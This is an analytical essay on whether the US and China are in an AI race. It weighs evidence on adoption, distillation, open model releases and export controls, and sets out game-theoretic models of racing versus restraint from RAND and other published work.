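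China leads on several measures of use. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models, seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 were Chinese. But between May and September 2025, companies with closed models received 96 percent of the money spent on models there. According to Minval, Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined. Many industrial robots only repeat programmed movements, though, so this figure is a better measure of automation than of AI use.

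Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that China may be years ahead in putting AI to work. They cite 18 fully automated port terminals, 260 hospitals that use DeepSeek, and Tsinghua University's Agent Hospital, which they describe as a facility where virtual doctors treat thousands of patients a day with 93 percent accuracy. But the original 2024 project was a simulation in which the patients were virtual too, and the accuracy figure came from exam questions. The general claim about ports and factories is still plausible, but the numbers behind an "adoption gap" need to be checked as carefully as the CIA's economists checked the tail numbers of Soviet bombers.

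The Foreign Policy article that Minval summarises compares Washington's attention to model scores with its overestimate of Soviet missiles in 1957. The comparison is only partly fair, because most of the supposed Soviet missiles did not exist, while the Chinese models do and anyone can test them. The better point is that scores measure capabilities, and a government also has to judge a rival's intentions. A country could be three months behind because it is trying hard to overtake the leader or because following closely takes few resources.

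### What distillation shows

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from training competing products on their models' answers. Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

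Graylin says most AI companies distil each other's models, including American companies among themselves. He thinks Chinese companies simply get caught more often. An American company can see who sends questions to a model on its own servers, but Moonshot can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded.

People also disagree about how much distillation helps. According to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said distillation wasn't enough to explain how well Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, performed. Ball had by then joined OpenAI, which would look better if its rivals' success came from copying, so his opinion carries some weight. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, and two people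 familiar with Chinese developers who called it one reason among several.

Distillation is good evidence that Chinese companies want to catch up and don't mind how, but weak evidence that they expect to reach superintelligence first, because a company can't learn from a rival's model what the rival hasn't yet discovered. It could still help them overtake later by saving computing power for their own research.

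### What Chinese companies are selling

Chinese AI companies have ordinary commercial reasons for most of what they do. According to Graylin, MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue from customers abroad, and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) earns more than 60 percent from installing models on business customers' own machines. Alibaba released its Qwen models openly to attract customers to its cloud service, and DeepSeek released its own models openly to attract researchers. Graylin adds that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before January 2025, which suggests that DeepSeek was not running a state project.

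Chinese companies' open release of their models is the strongest single piece of evidence that China is not racing for a secret, decisive technology. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 openly, and the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built one of its own models on it. No country in the nuclear arms race published working bomb designs for its rivals. If the Chinese government thought the next model might decide the fate of the world, it would presumably have stopped Moonshot from releasing K2.5.

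Releasing models for free is weaker evidence against a race for customers and influence, because free models are a good way to win both. A company that is behind also has less to lose by giving its model away, so Chinese companies might stop if they took the lead. Alibaba is already debating whether free release costs it too much revenue. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Meta, said that people outside the Chinese companies "honestly don't know why" those companies release their models.

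Open release also limits what Beijing could offer in a future agreement, because China could promise to stop releasing new models but could not recall those already released. In August 2026 Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because it worried about the model's hacking abilities. After the release, people downloaded the model more than 1.4 million times, and within days a developer had posted a version without its safeguards.

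### Export controls that fit neither story

Neither the United States nor China appears to be racing as hard as it could. The Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China, when an all-out race would mean withholding them. Beijing then required its companies to get approval before buying the chips, when an all-out race would mean buying every one on offer. By the spring of 2026 none had been sold, according to remarks by the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that Graylin cites.

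Some American officials hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, and Nvidia wanted the revenue. Beijing wanted its companies to buy from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei so that those chipmakers could improve. This suggests that Beijing is preparing for a competition that lasts a decade or more. A government that expected a winner to emerge in the next two years would probably take the better chips now and worry about independence later.

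American policy has also changed direction several times. In June 2026 the government suddenly restricted exports of the most advanced models, and Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide, according to Minval. By November Washington was also tightening chip rules. An analyst in Beijing who knew only of the H200 decision would draw a very different conclusion about American aims from one who knew only of the June restrictions.

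On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A country in an arms race would restrict foreign access to its technology, but the draft exempts anything already public through open release or research papers, promises simpler licences for open-source exports, and doesn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or an app. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export. Under these rules a Chinese company could still release its best model openly, though it might need permission to install a restricted model in a foreign data centre.

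The most likely explanation of all this is that China is trying hard to catch up in models, become independent in chips and lead in using AI, but has not committed to a sprint for superintelligence. That could change quickly if its leaders came to think self-improving AI was close, and it could also change if they came to think the Americans were sprinting.

### The same facts and different choices

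The earlier example of two states choosing between restraint and a build-up can also show how a belief about a rival produces a race. The table gives one government's payoffs, with numbers slightly different from those in the earlier example. The other government faces the same choice.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is again the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* + 2. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds.

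Now suppose that one government remembers a surprise attack or a broken treaty and starts with a *p* of 0.2, while the other has happier memories and starts at 0.6. Both then learn, for example, that the rival has turned down advanced chips, and both correctly judge that a rival that is holding back is three times as likely to do this as one that is racing.

Each government updates its belief by converting it to odds and multiplying by three. The suspicious government's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which raises its *p* from 0.2 to 0.43. The trusting government's odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5, which raises its *p* from 0.6 to 0.82. The suspicious government races and the trusting one holds back, although both saw the same facts and took them into account.

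A second, equally strong and independent piece of evidence would raise the suspicious government's estimate to 0.69, slightly above two thirds, and it would hold back too. Memory in this example delays the right decision but doesn't prevent it. However, the rival may react before the second piece of evidence arrives.

Suppose that the trusting government sees the other one racing, and thinks a state that intends to keep racing is three times as likely to do this as one that will restrain itself. Its *p* falls from 0.82 to 0.6, which is below the two-thirds threshold, so it races too. The suspicious government now has proof that its rival is racing, and will probably never learn that it caused this. Each government gets a payoff of 2, instead of the 4 it would have got if both had restrained themselves.

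This can happen only if winning isn't too attractive. If racing alone is worth 3.5 instead of 3, a government holds back only if *p* is above 0.8, so the trusting government, at 0.82, barely does. If racing alone is worth 5, the expected value of racing is 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint for any *p*, so each government would race even if it were certain that the other would not.

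The value of winning therefore matters as much as memory. If the payoff from racing alone is 3, overestimating China's hostility can cause a race. If it is 5, correcting that overestimate won't prevent one, though correcting beliefs about the value of winning might. Someone who persuades both governments that AI will bring a decisive advantage may raise that payoff from 3 to 5, whether or not such an advantage is possible.

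### Published models of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon 2025), reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Two countries each choose between a steady path to AGI and a faster, riskier one. The country that arrives first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either speeds up, both lose *c* because of the extra risk of catastrophe.

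Speeding up therefore brings a gain of *G* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If *G* is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both speed up, although both would be better off if neither did. If *G* is smaller than *c*, they are in a coordination game, in which each country speeds up if it expects the other to and keeps to the steady path otherwise.

The report does not calculate how much trust the coordination game requires, but the answer follows from the game's payoffs. A country that speeds up always gains *G*. It adds the cost *c* only if the other country was holding back, because otherwise both would incur it anyway. So restraint is better only if *pc* is greater than *G*, which means *p* must be greater than *G*/*c*. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is a quarter, *G* is 2. If *c* is 3, the threshold is two thirds, as in the simpler example. If *A* then rises above 14, the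 threshold exceeds 1 and no amount of trust is enough.

Abraham and colleagues deliberately leave memory out of their model. They assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks and rewards, and they list differing perceptions among the things future work should add. But they say a country will want to speed up whenever it believes its rival will, so they recommend ways for each side to verify what the other is doing. Verification would be most useful in the coordination game, because in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a country that proved its restraint would only show its rival that racing was safe.

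The model also allows for several rounds before AGI arrives. Restraint can then hold even where the prize alone would lead to racing, if careful development is more profitable in the meantime and AGI isn't expected soon. Suppose racing for the prize is worth 1 point more than restraint, and careful development earns half a point more per round until AGI arrives. Restraint is then stable only if the chance of AGI in each round is below one third. Someone who convinces both governments that AGI will arrive next year therefore makes restraint harder, even without making any claim about China.

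*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay from 2026, focuses on the danger of losing control of AI. If winning has value *W* and losing control does harm *D*, racing against a restrained rival has more expected harm than benefit once the chance of losing control exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 percent. Above it, the countries are in a stag hunt, a coordination game named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Just above 10 percent, a government would need to be nearly certain that its rival will show restraint for restraint to be its better choice. If both governments put the chance of losing control at 20 percent, restraint is better for each as long as it thinks the other is at least 44 percent likely to restrain itself.

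Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue for much the same view in *The Manhattan Trap*, and call it a trust dilemma. They think the assumptions behind a race are that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states want above all to survive. The same assumptions, they argue, also imply that racing is extremely dangerous, because it could start a great-power war, let AI escape control or undermine liberal democracy. Root (2026) similarly finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

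These arguments hold only if both governments take the danger seriously. If Washington alone did, Beijing would race anyway, and Washington would then have to race too. Klaassen and McDonald mention a survey in which students at elite Chinese universities ranked misaligned AI last among existential risks, behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. But students don't make policy, and Xi has talked about the danger of losing control. Trump calls worries about it a conspiracy, so it isn't obvious which government would be the obstacle.

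In Graylin's version of the stag hunt, the United States is chasing the stag of superintelligence alone, while China collects hares by putting AI to practical use. The analogy is vivid, but it assumes that a single country can't reach superintelligence by itself, which people who want to race deny.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the oldest of these models, finds that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities. It assumes that several teams are already racing. Each team's score is its skill minus the care it takes over safety, and the highest score wins. The less care the winner took, the more likely a disaster is. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds if another team succeeds. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

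In a modeled race between two teams, skill and carelessness count equally and enmity is at its maximum. If neither team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both know everything about each other's skill, the chance rises to 67 percent, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. Halving enmity reduces the chance to zero when the teams know nothing about skill and to 42 percent when they know everything. With five teams, maximum enmity and no information, the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

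Of the factors in this model, historical memory is most likely to affect enmity. An American official who thinks of a Chinese success as another Pearl Harbor would accept more risk to prevent it than one who thinks of it as another Toyota. The model also complicates the advice to improve intelligence before sprinting. Better intelligence can prevent a race if it shows that a rival isn't racing, as in the example of the two governments, but it could make the leader of a race more reckless if it shows that a rival is only 93 days behind.

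None of these models can be used to estimate how likely a race is, because nobody has measured the payoffs. A researcher can get a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt by choosing different numbers for the prize and the danger. The models are useful for finding out which beliefs matter, but they are not proof for either side.

### Whether race talk has changed policy

The clearest attempt to turn race talk into American law failed. In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. But the ban was a small part of the bill, and at least one member who voted for the bill said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was there. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senators had heard the same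 warnings about China, but nearly all of them decided that other concerns mattered more.

Trump had more success acting alone. In January 2025 he signed an order to remove AI rules that he considered a barrier to American leadership, and that December he signed another that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The December order describes the country as in a race with its adversaries. Trump used the idea of a race to justify deregulating AI, but it is harder to tell whether it motivated him, since he has also cut regulations in many industries where competition with China was not a concern.

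New Chinese models regularly restart the argument. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, David Sacks said it showed that the United States couldn't risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, thought such models might make the government question whether it should review American models before release. A test result can affect policy this way even if no one mentions Sputnik. It can also lead to more regulation, because the same fear of China supports tighter chip controls.

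Chinese government responses to American actions are easier to find than responses to American statements. After the United States restricted advanced chips in 2022, China put more money into its own chip industry, and it later pressed AI companies to use Chinese chips. Chinese strategists did pay close attention to American AI plans before 2017, but largely as a model to copy.

Two plans published in July 2025 offer a rough natural test of whether American talk of a race prompts the same from China. The White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and three days later China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that called for international cooperation. The American plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies, while the Chinese plan does not name the United States, so Graylin is wrong that neither plan mentions the other country. China did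 not respond with race talk that week, but officials had prepared its plan for a conference long before, and a government that was racing would also have good reason to sound cooperative.

Better evidence that American race talk can cause a race would be a rise in Chinese spending on frontier models after a burst of such talk that came without new restrictions. This is hard to find because the US government usually talks about a race and imposes restrictions at the same time. The chip controls are enough to explain most of what China has visibly sped up, and Chinese leaders would probably have responded to them in much the same way if no American had called AI a race.
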